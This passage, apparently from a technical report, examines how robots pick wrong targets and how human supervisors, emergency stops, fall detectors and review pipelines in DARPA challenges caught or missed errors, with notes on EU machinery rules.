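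The winners had removed text from their model and given it a learned code for each of the 50 tasks, since the competition never tested new instructions. A misunderstood word therefore could not have caused the shoe to end up in the fridge. The network was given the code for its task and still carried out part of another. The winners suspected that tasks with similar views could confuse it.

Some support for that came in 2026, when the challenge grew to 100 tasks, 17 of which started in the same kitchen. He and his colleagues divided the tasks into groups so that no two in a group started in the same room of the same house, then trained an add-on to their network for each group. The average score rose from 0.434 to 0.494. The add-ons also involved extra training and data, so the separation may explain only part of the increase.

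According to He and colleagues, the winning score rose from 0.260 in 2025 to 0.683 in 2026, and the winner's share of fully successful attempts rose from 12.4% to 48.2%. The 2025 winners came ninth in 2026 with a new version of their policy. On ten tasks that they reviewed in both years, errors of order fell from 13.0 to 6.7 episodes, while dexterity errors stayed at around 30. They divided any episode with several causes equally among those causes. Again, none of their labels was for a wrong object.

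Many of the 2025 order errors were traced to the demonstrations. Operators had kept moving the robot after finishing a task, and the policy often learned from these leftover frames to stop before the task was done. Demonstrations take the place of a reward in this kind of training, so the flaw was close to a misspecified objective, and trimming the leftover frames was the right kind of repair.

One of their failures resembles the LIBERO tests. On the bacon-cooking task, the score fell from 0.757 in 2025 to zero. In seven of the ten test scenes, the tray of bacon was on a fridge shelf about 41 centimetres lower than in every demonstration. The policy also scored zero in the other three scenes, so the lower shelf can't fully explain the failure.

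The challenge's scoring makes wrong targets hard to find. It checks only the final state of the objects that the task names, so a robot loses no points for carrying an unrelated object to the fridge. Rasouli and colleagues proposed scores that also deduct points for dropping or displacing other objects involved in the task. These would catch some wrong targets, but a robot that gently put the wrong object away might still lose no points.

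### What robot models can do now

In July 2026, Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics 2, a model that can control a humanoid's whole body, from the feet to the fingertips (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reported that the model can also coordinate several robots and adapt to a new machine in a few hours, but that DeepMind's own figures show robots are still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

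General-purpose language models can control robots too. He and colleagues cite a system built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that fully completed 37% of the 100 tasks in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, with one attempt at each. Each task took more than 400 minutes on average, including preparation. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control the robot's joints directly but could complete real tasks by supervising a pretrained controller.

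Larchenko and colleagues gave 14 of the challenge's tasks to GPT-6 Astra, which wrote short programs to measure positions and send the gripper to them. It scored 0.639, compared with 0.108 for their learned policy. They had chosen tasks the policy did badly on, and the language model first practised each one in simulation. The model also took about 17 times longer than real time. It failed mainly because it was imprecise, for example by pouring badly or knocking things over.

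With this way of working, an investigator can often find the target in the programs and written reasoning, which a single network does not provide. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) used such records to study 100 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to follow walking directions through simulated buildings. Of 18 failures, 7 came from choosing the wrong object or opening. For example, when told to take "the leftmost door", the model chose an open door in the centre of its first view, although a scan had shown a doorway on another wall.

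Written reasoning needs to be checked against the camera frames. The researchers first diagnosed each failure from the log text alone, then compared the diagnosis with the frames. They refined the explanation in 16 of the 18 cases and moved the other two to a different category.

*RoboQuest* (2026) separates failures to see from failures to act on what was seen. Its robots had to search, inspect and test things, and the researchers attributed each failure to the first thing that went wrong. For GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, missing evidence accounted for 38% to 41% of failures. A better camera would do little to prevent another 25% to 34%, in which the evidence was in view but the model made the wrong decision, for example by misreading a label or never retrieving a target it had spotted.

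Visual perception is a weak point for AI models even when they aren't controlling a robot. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models questions that most people find easy, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. The test contains only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the 73% applies to this test and not to robots in general. On some spatial questions, the best models now score higher than people. *FlowBench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about relations such as left and right, compared with 87.2% for people, though the model and the people answered different sets of questions.

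Kelly and colleagues' results also suggest that visual errors repeat. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. To pass a question group, a model had to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each, or 16 answers in all. If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would pass about 61% of the groups (0.97¹⁶). The five models passed 85.8% on average, so their errors must cluster on particular questions. A robot that misidentifies an object will therefore often do so again when it looks again, much as a ball detector keeps accepting the same shoe.

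## Human checks before a detection counts

Visual errors tend to repeat, so having the same software look again is a weak check. A person looking at the same picture is less likely to make the same mistake. In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, the leading teams had a person review their robots' detections before submitting them, which shows how well such checks work under time pressure.

*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, by Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, describes the rules of the September 2021 final. Each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, and only one member, the supervisor, could manage the robots during the run. To score, a report had to name the right class of object and place it within five metres of its actual location. According to *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, by Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), each team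 could submit 45 reports for the 40 objects, a much tighter limit than the 40 reports for 20 objects in earlier rounds. Supervisors learned immediately whether each report had scored.

Two of the eight teams, CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61, tied at 23 points. CERBERUS won because it submitted its last successful report slightly earlier, as Robohub's *Team CERBERUS wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* explains. MARBLE, led by the University of Colorado Boulder, came third with 18.

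### One drill, from camera to score

MARBLE scored its first point for a power drill that a four-legged robot passed at the first junction. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps that took the detection from the robot's camera to DARPA's scoring server.

1. A detection network on the robot examined up to 40 images a second. It drew a box around the drill and named its class.
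2. The software looked up the distance to the drill in a 3D map that the robot was building with its laser scanner. From this and the robot's own position, it calculated where the drill was on the course.
3. A filter treated detections of the same class within five metres of each other as one object. It waited for five to ten of them, then took the median position.
4. The robot sent the class, the position and a compressed picture over a wireless network to the supervisor's computer at the entrance.
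5. The supervisor could correct the class or position, submit the report or ignore it.
6. DARPA's server compared the report with the surveyed position. The report was 0.57 metres out and scored, 68 seconds into the run.

Class errors arise at the first step, while position errors can arise at the second, or earlier if the robot has misjudged its own location. The picture helps the supervisor check the class much more than the position, because a drill looks the same wherever the software has placed it on the map.

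MARBLE's robots found phones and illuminated cubes by their Bluetooth signals, and gas by carbon dioxide concentration. These sensors did not measure distance, so the software reported the robot's own position at the moment of detection.

### Wrong class and wrong position

MARBLE submitted 34 reports. Of these, 18 scored, 11 gave positions more than five metres off, and five were false. All 11 position errors involved phones, cubes or gas. Every successful report of an object that the cameras had detected was accurate to within three metres.

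Three of the false reports were for gas in a place where two robots had measured raised carbon dioxide but DARPA had put no gas. Another was for a backpack in an unclear picture, and one was for a fire extinguisher that the supervisor accidentally resubmitted. Biggie and colleagues count four false reports in their text and five in their tables, and the extra one may be this duplicate or the backpack.

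The supervisor corrected some positions by combining reports. Two robots reported the same cube at positions 10.73 and 9.42 metres from its true one. The supervisor used both failed reports to choose a new position, submitted it 22 seconds after the second report, and scored with an error of 1.83 metres. Only one robot reported another cube, on a steep slope, and its position was off by 8.24 metres. The supervisor tried two nearby positions and was off by 12 and then 20 metres. A person can correct a position by combining independent evidence, but can do little more than guess without it.

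The supervisor was better at judging camera images. The robots sent 21 reports based on them. Eleven showed real objects, and the supervisor submitted six of these and ignored the other five as repeats. The team counted the remaining ten reports as false, and the supervisor ignored them all.

Many of the mistakes MARBLE's detector made involved vents. The team had trained it on a vent with white panels added for support, and the vents in the final looked different. The detector identified none of them correctly and mistook many white walls for vents. A person can usually tell a wall from a vent, but may also learn to distrust every vent report. The supervisor discarded one vent report as false, although it was 3.93 metres from a real vent according to DARPA's survey. The team thought the surveyed position was about two metres off, so it is unclear whether the report deserved a point.

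The supervisor also used the robots' video to score five objects that the detectors had not reported, four live and one from stored images near the end of the run. These five made up more than a quarter of the team's points, and the team would not have scored them if the supervisor had only approved or rejected reports.

### Flag generously, filter later

The NASA-led team CoSTAR designed its software around the different strengths of robots and people. *Early Recall, Late Precision* (Lei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a pipeline in which the robots first flag anything that might be an object, and later stages remove the false detections. This order matters because a later stage cannot restore an object that an earlier stage has discarded.

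The pipeline has seven stages. A neural network detects objects in the images, and a colour filter removes detections with implausible colours, such as a blue backpack when all the backpacks in the competition are red. The robot then merges repeated detections of the same object and sends the base station only objects it has seen more than once. Software at the base station merges reports from different robots and ranks them, and the supervisor makes the final decision.

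The ranking score for a single detection is

network confidence × colour score × size score,

where each score lies between 0 and 1. A detection with a confidence of 0.8, a colour score of 0.9 and a size score of 0.5 would therefore get 0.36. Multiplying means that one poor match pulls the whole score down, however confident the network is. The software averages this score over all the detections in a report and reduces it if there were only a few.

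Lei and colleagues measured the stages' performance in a 30-minute preliminary run and in the final. The figures cover three robots and only objects that cameras could detect. The researchers estimated that a person needs about 7.5 seconds to judge each item.

| Stage | Items to review, preliminary run | Review time | Items to review, final | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the detector and colour filter | 9,064 | 19 hours | 7,655 | 16 hours |
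| After merging on the robots | 283 | 35 minutes | 305 | 38 minutes |
| After merging at the base | 60 | 7.5 minutes | 52 | 6.5 minutes |

Nine real objects in the preliminary run and all four in the final survived every automatic stage. With each object counted once, precision (the share of detected objects that were real) rose from 3% to 16% in the preliminary run and from 0.8% to 7.7% in the final. The supervisor then removed all the remaining false objects, 48 in each run, but also rejected a real backpack that was far away in a dark area.

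These results are very good, but the sample is small. A pipeline that lost one object in five would still have about a 5% chance of keeping all 13. Good filtering also couldn't make up for robots that failed to reach the objects. CoSTAR scored more than any other team in that preliminary round but came fifth in the final, where its three robots encountered only four objects that their cameras could detect.

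### Flooding the supervisor

CoSTAR adopted the pipeline after a February 2020 round in which its supervisor failed to pick out some real objects in time because they were mixed with hundreds of false ones. The robots had found those objects, so better detection would not have helped. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of false detections but risked discarding real objects.

CSIRO Data61, a team led by Australia's national science agency, let more detections through to its human supervisor than CoSTAR did in the final and still tied for first. Kottege, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy*, report that the supervisor received 203 detections during the hour-long run, and 29 of them were real objects. At CoSTAR's estimate of 7.5 seconds each, reviewing them all would have taken about 25 minutes.

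| Team in the final | Reports reaching the supervisor | Reports of real objects | Share real | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIRO Data61 | 203 | 29 | 14% | 23 |
| MARBLE, cameras only | 21 | 11 | 52% | 18 |
| CoSTAR, three robots' cameras | 52 | 4 | 8% | 13 |

The final scores include objects found in other ways, such as by radio signals, so two of them exceed the number of real reports. MARBLE's filter was the strictest and gave its supervisor the least to read, but its detectors missed the five objects that the supervisor found in the video. CSIRO Data61's robots passed only three objects without detecting them. The comparison is rough because the robots took different routes, but one would expect a stricter filter to miss more objects.

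CSIRO Data61's robots shared a record of what they had already reported, which saved the supervisor 27 repeat reports in the final. They also sent a new picture whenever they got at least a metre closer to an object, because supervisors had sometimes been unable to confirm real objects that were too small or badly lit in the first picture.

Some false detections had a cause that the team could remove. In the team's first preliminary run, the supervisor received 188 camera reports, of which 175 were false. About a quarter of the false reports showed parts of the robots themselves, because the team had misconfigured the software meant to mask them out. The team fixed this before the next run, when the number of false reports fell to 95. Noticing that such pictures all show the same thing takes much less work than rejecting them one at a time.

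A busy supervisor can miss detections even when the queue is short. Three of the objects that MARBLE failed to report had appeared in pictures or video that reached its supervisor, who missed them because of other work. One was a vent. Seven minutes before the end, a robot's detector mistook a bucket below the vent for the vent itself, and the robot reported a position only 1.24 metres out. The real vent was easy to see in the picture, but the supervisor never noticed the report, partly because the display did not draw enough attention to new reports. CSIRO Data61's supervisor also left a gas detection and two phone detections unreported because they were hard to locate at a busy time near the end.

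Kottege and colleagues cite an analysis in which the challenge's organisers called the supervisor both crucial to the mission and its weak link. The records of MARBLE and CSIRO Data61 support both descriptions.

### Sixteen missions, with and without steering

Robinson and colleagues studied 16 missions with CSIRO Data61's robots to find out how much the supervisor contributes beyond what the robots can do alone. Four were existing recordings of cave runs, all with a supervisor in control. The other 12 were a controlled experiment at the agency's test site in Brisbane, with 16 objects to find in each 30-minute run.

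In six of these runs, one of two experienced supervisors could redirect or drive the robots at any time. In the other six, the robots explored without direction. A person still confirmed every detection before it counted, because the detectors produced too many false positives. The experiment therefore tested the value of steering the robots, but it cannot show what would happen without human checks.

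| | Supervisor could steer | Robots explored alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Time to the first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| From detection to human review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| From review to score | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

Teams whose supervisors steered the robots found nine more objects and covered about 11% more ground. But these supervisors took longer to look at what the robots had found, and much longer to turn it into a score. They also reported a higher mental workload. These results suggest that steering and checking draw on the same attention.

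The order of the runs is another possible explanation. Each supervisor first steered the robots through a course, then watched them explore it on their own. By the second run the supervisor had seen where the objects were, which probably made the pictures quicker to confirm. Supervisors also had less to do for each report in the runs without steering, because they weren't allowed to correct a class or position. One supervisor admitted submitting some reports late during a run without steering, after "being distracted by robots doing cool things". The experiment can't show how much of the difference in delays came from steering.

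The advantage in objects found also varied between pairs of runs. In one pair, a narrow gap stopped the unsteered robots, and a supervisor guided the steered ones through. In the last pair, both teams found all 16 objects, and the unsteered robots finished four minutes sooner. With only six pairs of runs and two supervisors, a single obstacle can account for much of the difference. After watching the robots explore alone, both supervisors said they would intervene less in future.

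### Fourteen minutes of driving

Biggie and Heckman's *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems* identifies two critical interventions in MARBLE's final. The supervisor spent four minutes driving a robot through a narrow cave passage and later ten minutes driving another through fog, a total of 14 of the 60 minutes.

In both places the robot's settings had held it back. Before the run, the team had set a wide safety margin around each robot, so the software could not plan a path through the passage. In the fog the software could plan a path, but its estimate of what the robot would discover on the other side was too low to send it through. The supervisor judged that the passage probably led to a larger cave, and that the robot at the fog had no more useful task.

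Biggie and colleagues write that the drive through the cave earned two points and the drive through the fog earned six. Their summary table reverses these figures, but the list of individual reports supports the text. Eight of the team's 18 points therefore depended on the two drives. The supervisor had less time to check reports during the drives, and submitted only one in the ten minutes in the fog.

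The supervisor overrode cautious settings in both drives so the robots could reach objects they would not otherwise have seen. Neither drive corrected a wrong target. MARBLE lost far more points to mobility problems than to mistaken detections, since its robots never got near 15 of the 40 objects.

### When a check is worth the time

A supervisor can submit a report unread, check it first or ignore it. The best choice depends on the value of a report slot and of the supervisor's time. Let p be the probability that the report would score, v the number of points the slot would probably earn if saved for another report, and c the number of points the supervisor could earn elsewhere in the time a check takes. If the supervisor always judges correctly, the choices are worth

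- submit unread: p − v
- check first: p(1 − v) − c
- ignore: 0.

A checked report uses a slot only if it is good, so the second line multiplies v by p. Checking is better than ignoring the report when p > c/(1 − v), and better than submitting it unread when p < 1 − c/v.

MARBLE's supervisor earned eight points from 838 seconds of driving, or about one point per 100 seconds, so a 7.5-second check uses driving time worth about 0.075 points. If saving a report slot is worth 0.25 points, the supervisor should ignore reports with less than a 10% chance of scoring, submit those with more than a 70% chance without checking them, and check the rest. This adds the option of asking a person to the threshold for acting on a ball detection.

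The example helps to explain why CoSTAR filtered before asking its supervisor. In the preliminary run, about 3% of the objects its detector flagged were real, too few to justify a check under the example's assumptions. After filtering, 16% were real, and the expected net gain from a check was about 0.04 points. CSIRO Data61's reports, 14% of them real, were also marginally worth checking.

A slot becomes less valuable as a run nears its end. Early on, submitting every report unread would use up all 45 slots. In the last minute, a spare slot is worth nothing, so the supervisor should submit any doubtful report without checking it. MARBLE finished with 11 of its 45 slots unused. It could have used one for a vent report that was close enough to score but that its supervisor never noticed.

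Without a limit on reports, v would be zero throughout, and a team could submit everything its robots detected. DARPA wanted teams to check their detections, and the limit gave them a reason to. In a real search, a false report might send rescuers into a dangerous tunnel for nothing, so v would be much higher and fewer reports would be safe to submit without a human check.

The formulas optimistically assume that the supervisor makes no mistakes. CoSTAR's supervisor rejected one of nine real objects in the preliminary run. If that rate were typical, checking would earn about 11% less, even before accounting for the time it takes, and submitting detections unchecked would become the better choice at a somewhat lower probability of their being correct.

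### Reports that can wait

Human confirmation worked in the Subterranean Challenge partly because the objects didn't move. A report of a backpack earned the same point after five minutes as after fifty, except in a tie-break. The robot could also keep exploring while its report waited in the supervisor's queue.

This mattered more because robots were often out of radio contact. In CSIRO Data61's final run, one robot fell deep in the cave and could not reach the base. Another passed close enough to collect some of its data, but also fell later. A third then made contact, and the team's last successful report reached DARPA with 25 seconds left. Robots that needed permission after every detection would have spent much of the hour standing still.

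The same kind of check could suit a household robot about to pick up a tin of soup, because the tin will not move and a person can tell from a picture whether it is the right one. The robot could ask only when its estimate is uncertain, so that the person does not have to approve every movement.

A human check would not have prevented the collision between the MIT and Cornell cars. Cornell's car began tracking MIT's as a moving object one second before impact, whereas CoSTAR's supervisor needed five to ten seconds to judge a single picture. In Robinson and colleagues' experiment, even supervisors who had no robots to steer took more than a minute on average to look at a new detection. A football robot has slightly more time and can delay a shot until its pose estimate is certain enough, but its opponents will not wait for a person to approve the kick. When a robot must act within a second,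 a person can set its limits beforehand or press an emergency stop, but cannot usefully confirm each target.

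## Stopping the robot, and errors by its operators

An emergency stop protects people only if someone uses it in time and the robot is safe once it has stopped. DARPA relied on such a stop in the Urban Challenge, where a person followed each driverless car and could stop it. In the Robotics Challenge eight years later, operators also guided the robots through tasks, and the operators' mistakes caused many of the falls and delays.

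### A chase driver behind every car

Fletcher and colleagues explain that the chase driver could send the car two radio commands. A pause command halted the car until it was safe to continue. A disable command killed the engine, and the team then had to recover the car. DARPA staff in a command centre also tracked every vehicle and could stop all the robots at once.

TerraMax, a 12-ton truck made by Oshkosh, showed why these powers were necessary. Oren, reporting from the course, heard that the truck had sat still for twenty minutes during a parking task, then suddenly accelerated, jumped a kerb and headed straight for a disused building. DARPA wrote that the truck stopped moments before going inside. Race control froze every vehicle on the course, including those with human drivers, but neither account makes clear whether that command or one from the chase driver stopped the truck.

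Neither account gives a cause. The long halt and sudden move would fit a recovery mode that relaxed its constraints after a timeout, as MIT's and Cornell's did, but a throttle fault could look the same from outside. Whoever stopped the truck could tell it was going the wrong way without knowing the cause, because it was driving at a building. Anyone watching also had reason to be ready after the truck had sat idle for twenty minutes.

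Pausing one robot can put another in danger. DARPA paused Knight Rider, the University of Central Florida's car, just after it changed lanes, so that its chase vehicle could catch up. Staff expected Little Ben, the University of Pennsylvania's car, to drive past in the other lane. But Little Ben had already checked for space and begun to change lanes too, and Knight Rider was now stopped in front of it. DARPA paused Little Ben in time to prevent a collision.

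DARPA's pause command reached MIT's car, Talos, only 0.4 seconds before it and Cornell's car collided. Talos was moving at about 2 m/s. At constant speed, a car covers 0.8 metres in 0.4 seconds at 2 m/s, and 6 metres at 15 m/s (54 km/h).

These distances don't allow for braking or for the time a person needs to react. If a car travels at speed v, the delay before the brakes act is t and the brakes slow the car at a rate a, the total stopping distance is

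d = v × t + v² / (2a).

If the delay is one second and the brakes slow the car by 5 m/s every second, a car travelling at 2 m/s needs 2.4 metres to stop, and one travelling at 15 m/s needs 37.5 metres. The distance is almost 16 times as long at 7.5 times the speed because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Oren reported that the fastest cars in the race ran close to the limit of 25 miles per hour. At that limit, a car with the same delay and braking would need about 24 metres to stop.

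Talos stopped 0.75 seconds after contact. DARPA would have had to send the pause command about that much earlier to stop it before contact, and Cornell's car might still have driven into it. It is also unclear how much the pause helped stop Talos, which was already coasting when the command arrived.

### When the operator makes the mistake

In the Robotics Challenge, remote operators chose targets for their robots and could take over their movements. Atkeson and colleagues found from the teams' own reports that each of the top six teams made at least one major operator error. These errors led to a fall, a long delay, a failed task or a reset, in which people had to go onto the course to rescue the robot.

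MIT's error on the first day is the best documented. Its robot, an Atlas humanoid built by Boston Dynamics, had driven the car with one foot on the accelerator. The software that controlled the foot should have been off before the robot got out, but it was still running, and the robot fell face first onto the asphalt. MIT reported that the fall broke the right arm and several important sensors, and that the reset added a ten-minute penalty. The operators had planned to do every task with the right hand, but they switched to the left and still earned seven of the eight points in 50 minutes.

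MIT's summary gave the cause as a human programming error, while a team member in Retro Report's *Teaching Robots to Do Easy Stuff Is Still Hard* called it a user error, explaining that the robot had a hundred processes running and someone forgot to turn one off. Both are partly right. The team's software led operators through each task step by step, and the step that turned off the foot control was missing. The operators noticed that the ankle was in the wrong position and tried to correct it manually, but the robot lost its balance as it stood up.

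The team had practised driving and getting out of the car many times, but its laboratory was too small to do one straight after the other, so the missing step had never mattered. Before the second day the team added the step to the task sequence, and the robot got out of the car without falling. Recording the failure only as "operator error" might have led to more operator training instead of this fix.

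Atkeson and colleagues give several reasons why operators made so many mistakes. Most teams were trying to finish quickly, and according to the reports, this caused problems for the operators, although no robot moved fast enough to lose control. Supervising a robot took months of practice. Operators also wanted to command the robot at many levels, from the speed of a single joint to a whole task, and to switch rapidly between them. This flexibility helps when an automatic behaviour fails, but it probably also makes it easier to forget which controls are active.

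The researchers entered the contest believing that the robots were the problem, but came to see the operators as the source of both the robots' good performance and many of their failures. They concluded that work on the interface between people and robots was the most cost-effective way to improve results. They argued that an interface should help prevent errors, reduce their effects and let the operator undo them. It should need no typing, have no check boxes and offer few choices. The best one might be a large green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button.

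They did not compare costs, so "most cost-effective" is a judgement. It is plausible, because adding a step or a warning to the software costs far less than redesigning an unreliable arm. An independent study, *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017), compared teams' control methods with their task attempts, times and critical incidents. Teams tended to do better if they balanced the operator's abilities with the robot's and combined data from several sensors in views from different angles. This correlation may not be causal, because teams with better interfaces may also have had better robots or more practice.

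The two-button interface is less convincing as a complete design, because operators often had to move individual limbs to recover a robot when something unexpected happened. A simple screen for normal work, with detailed controls available after a stop, would suit both situations better.

### Speed against caution at Carnegie Mellon

Two teams with members from Carnegie Mellon University handled time pressure differently. Tartan Rescue, whose robot was called CHIMP, tried to finish as fast as possible. WPI-CMU, a joint team with Worcester Polytechnic Institute, focused on scoring points and was content to finish within the hour.

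| | Tartan Rescue | WPI-CMU |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | CHIMP, with tracks on its limbs | Atlas, walking on two legs |
| First day | All eight tasks in under an hour, with one fall | Seven tasks, about 30 seconds inside the limit |
| Second day | Lost communications and crashed the car | Seven tasks, despite losing communications for at least six minutes |
| Falls and resets | Fell, but got up unaided | None |

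Most robots would have needed human help to continue after a fall like CHIMP's. Connecticut Public (2015) reported that CHIMP crashed to the ground in the doorway, contorted strangely for more than five minutes and got up by itself. It led after the first day and finished third overall.

WPI-CMU's robot took one 40-centimetre step every four seconds, an average of 0.1 m/s, although it could walk reliably at 0.4 m/s. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues explain in *No Falls, No Resets* that the slow pace let the team pause the robot at any point in a step and gave operators time to recover from problems. On the first day, for example, the robot put a foot down across two concrete blocks instead of on one. The operators noticed, stopped it and worked out a way to continue without a fall.

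These results are consistent with the argument for going slowly but can't prove it, because the teams had different robots, software and operators, and CHIMP's worst day included a fault its operators didn't cause. Both teams lost contact with their robots on the second day. WPI-CMU's robot was standing in front of the stairs, so the team lost only minutes. CHIMP lost communications during several tasks, including driving, and it crashed the car. Atkeson and colleagues think CHIMP could easily have been programmed to stop the car by itself.

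The competition also rewarded speed more than a robot's owner might. MIT and WPI-CMU both earned seven points on the first day. MIT's robot had broken an arm and needed people to stand it up, but its time was about ten minutes better, even with the penalty. At a contaminated disaster site, where nobody could have gone in to rescue the robot, WPI-CMU's run would have been far more useful.

### A robot that stops itself

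The WPI-CMU team had seen that robots often pushed or pulled themselves over, for example by pressing too hard on a wall. It wrote software to detect this early, including while the robot was using its arms, so that it did not rely only on its operators to notice trouble.

1. It compared the robot's actual movement with the movement its model predicted, and from the difference estimated how hard something was pushing the robot sideways, forwards or backwards.
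2. It calculated a "corrected capture point". The capture point is roughly the spot on the ground where a tipping robot would have to place its foot to come to rest. The correction allows for the push.
3. It checked whether this point lay in a safe region, somewhat smaller than the area spanned by the robot's feet.
4. If the point left that region, the software cancelled all arm movements and froze the robot in its current pose. The balance controller kept running.
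5. An operator then moved the robot back to a safe position.

In one direction, the corrected capture point is

c + s√(z/g) + Fz/(mg),

where c is the position of the robot's centre of mass above the ground, s is its speed, z is its height, m is the robot's mass, F is the push and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose a 160-kilogram robot has its centre of mass one metre up and is drifting backwards at 0.1 m/s, while a drill stuck in a wall pushes it backwards with a force of 80 newtons. The speed adds about 3 centimetres and the push about 5. The corrected point is therefore 8 centimetres behind the centre of mass, and it can leave the safe region while the centre of mass is still well inside.

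The team did not simply track the centre of mass because doing so usually gave a warning too late. The ordinary capture point ignores the push. The centre of pressure, where the robot's weight bears on its feet, was noisy and gave too many false alarms.

Atkeson and colleagues credit the detector with preventing two falls at the finals. In one case, the robot's right forearm failed as it began to cut a hole in a wall. The arm wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. The software froze the robot, and an operator recovered it. The robot lost the point for cutting but went on to the next task. During the earlier rehearsal, the padded cage around the robot's head had caught on a door frame. Using a related check, the walking software detected the sideways force, kept both feet on the ground and waited for an operator.

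IHMC, another team with an Atlas, warned its operators before the automatic stop. A beep sounded when the capture point was off by about 2 centimetres and became more frequent as the error increased. At 4 centimetres, the arms stopped. The team reported that operators no longer had to check every movement so carefully for collisions. It also found that the robot walked faster and fell less often when a fall would not end the run, because the operators' attitudes changed. Caution may therefore not always help, since nervous operators may make more mistakes than relaxed ones.

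WPI-CMU turned off its fall detection while the robot was getting out of the car. The task was complex and the robot's pose relative to the car was hard to estimate, so the team could not easily find a reliable way for the robot to recover by itself and would have relied on an operator. MIT turned off its recovery software during the same task for the same reasons, and on the first day its robot fell while the software was off. Anyone buying a robot with automatic fall protection should therefore ask when the protection is off.

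A balance detector also can't identify a wrong target, because a robot that smoothly picks up the wrong tin or walks steadily towards the wrong goal never leaves the safe region. To stop such a robot automatically, software would need a separate check on the target, such as a second sensor or a boundary the robot may not cross.

### How much two runs can prove

Among the teams that attempted every task, only WPI-CMU scored 14 out of 16 points with no falls or resets. But two runs without a fall are weak evidence of a low fall rate. A robot that falls in half its runs would complete two without falling a quarter of the time. With 95% confidence, the result rules out only fall rates above about 78%.

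The evidence for the detector itself is stronger in one respect, because the team recorded the forces and positions that triggered the freeze during drilling. These show that the robot was moving towards a fall, but not that it would certainly have fallen, since nobody repeated the failure with the detector turned off. A team with a safety rope and a spare robot could test this by applying the same push many times, with and without the freeze, and could also count how often the detector stops a robot that was in no danger.

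The operator errors come from voluntary reports that don't count the opportunities for error. All six of the top teams reported a major error, but a team that made one mistake in a thousand commands would look the same in these reports as a team that made one in fifty.

### Behaviours that worked only at home

Several teams built copies of the Robotics Challenge course and practised on them for months, but their robots still met small differences at the finals. The winning team, KAIST, had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. CHIMP had problems with changes in friction. The robot from the Japanese team AIST-NEDO misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimetres and fell as it came off the rough terrain. WPI-CMU had to change settings that had been stable throughout its tests, perhaps because the robot was running on a battery for the first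 time.

Atkeson and colleagues had seen the same thing in Learning Locomotion, an earlier DARPA project on legged robots. Behaviours that worked very well in their own and other laboratories failed or became erratic at a DARPA test site with a supposedly "identical" set-up. They describe the problem as frequent but don't give a count.

Software bugs also caused falls or poor performance at the finals for IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU, although all three teams had tested extensively in simulation and on their replicas. On the second day, MIT's robot fell when it turned to drop its drill, because its software confused an angle of 180 degrees with one of −180 degrees.

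Anyone who approves a robot based on test results faces the same difficulty. Thirty successful runs on one replica would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on that replica is below about 10%, but would show almost nothing about how the robot would perform with a longer drill bit. Varying the tools, floor, lighting and battery charge between runs would be more informative. So would testing whole sequences of tasks, since MIT's robot fell from the car because of the change between two tasks that each worked. The approval should also name the hardware and software versions tested, because parts can change late in preparations. WPI-CMU received new electric forearms late, and they often failed.

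Atkeson and colleagues doubt that more simulation, repeated software tests or mathematical proofs would have made much difference, because these depend on a model that leaves out dust, heat, worn joints and much else. They ask whether reliable robots will require far more testing in varied real conditions, as carmakers do at great expense. They believe more time on their own replica would have helped. Testing on a replica is a good way to find faults, but a robot's success there is a poor reason to remove its supervisor on the first day at a new site.

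### Checks before a robot works near people

A site manager should first establish who can stop the robot and how long they take to do it. The people who will do the job should be timed from when a hazard appears, not from when they press the button. This delay limits how fast the robot can safely travel. Suppose people can step out three metres in front of a robot, its supervisor takes one second to press the button, and the robot then brakes at 2 m/s². By the earlier formula, it should travel no faster than 2 m/s. If the supervisor is also watching other robots, the delay will be longer and the speed limit lower.

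The European Union's Machinery Directive covers most robots sold there until a new regulation replaces it in January 2027. It sets no such figure, but generally requires an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly, and that halts the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks. A manager still has to work out whether a robot stops fast enough for a particular corridor.

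The robot's state once it stops matters as much as the delay before it stops. A paused car can stay still with its brakes on, although it may block another vehicle, as Knight Rider did. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so WPI-CMU's freeze left the balance controller on. The manager should test a stop mid-step, with a load in the robot's hands and with the radio link cut. For machines under wireless control, the directive requires an automatic stop when the correct signals no longer arrive. CHIMP's crash shows the value of that rule, but if the robot is driving, the team would have to make sure that the car stops too.

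The robot's log should let an investigator reconstruct the robot's decisions and the supervisor's. It should record the current target, the objects detected, the active controls, every human command and the software version, all on one clock. MIT and Cornell could place DARPA's pause within the last half-second before their collision because Talos had logged it. From 20 January 2027, the new EU Machinery Regulation will require manufacturers to make it possible to keep records of interventions and safety-software versions for five years, and data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year.

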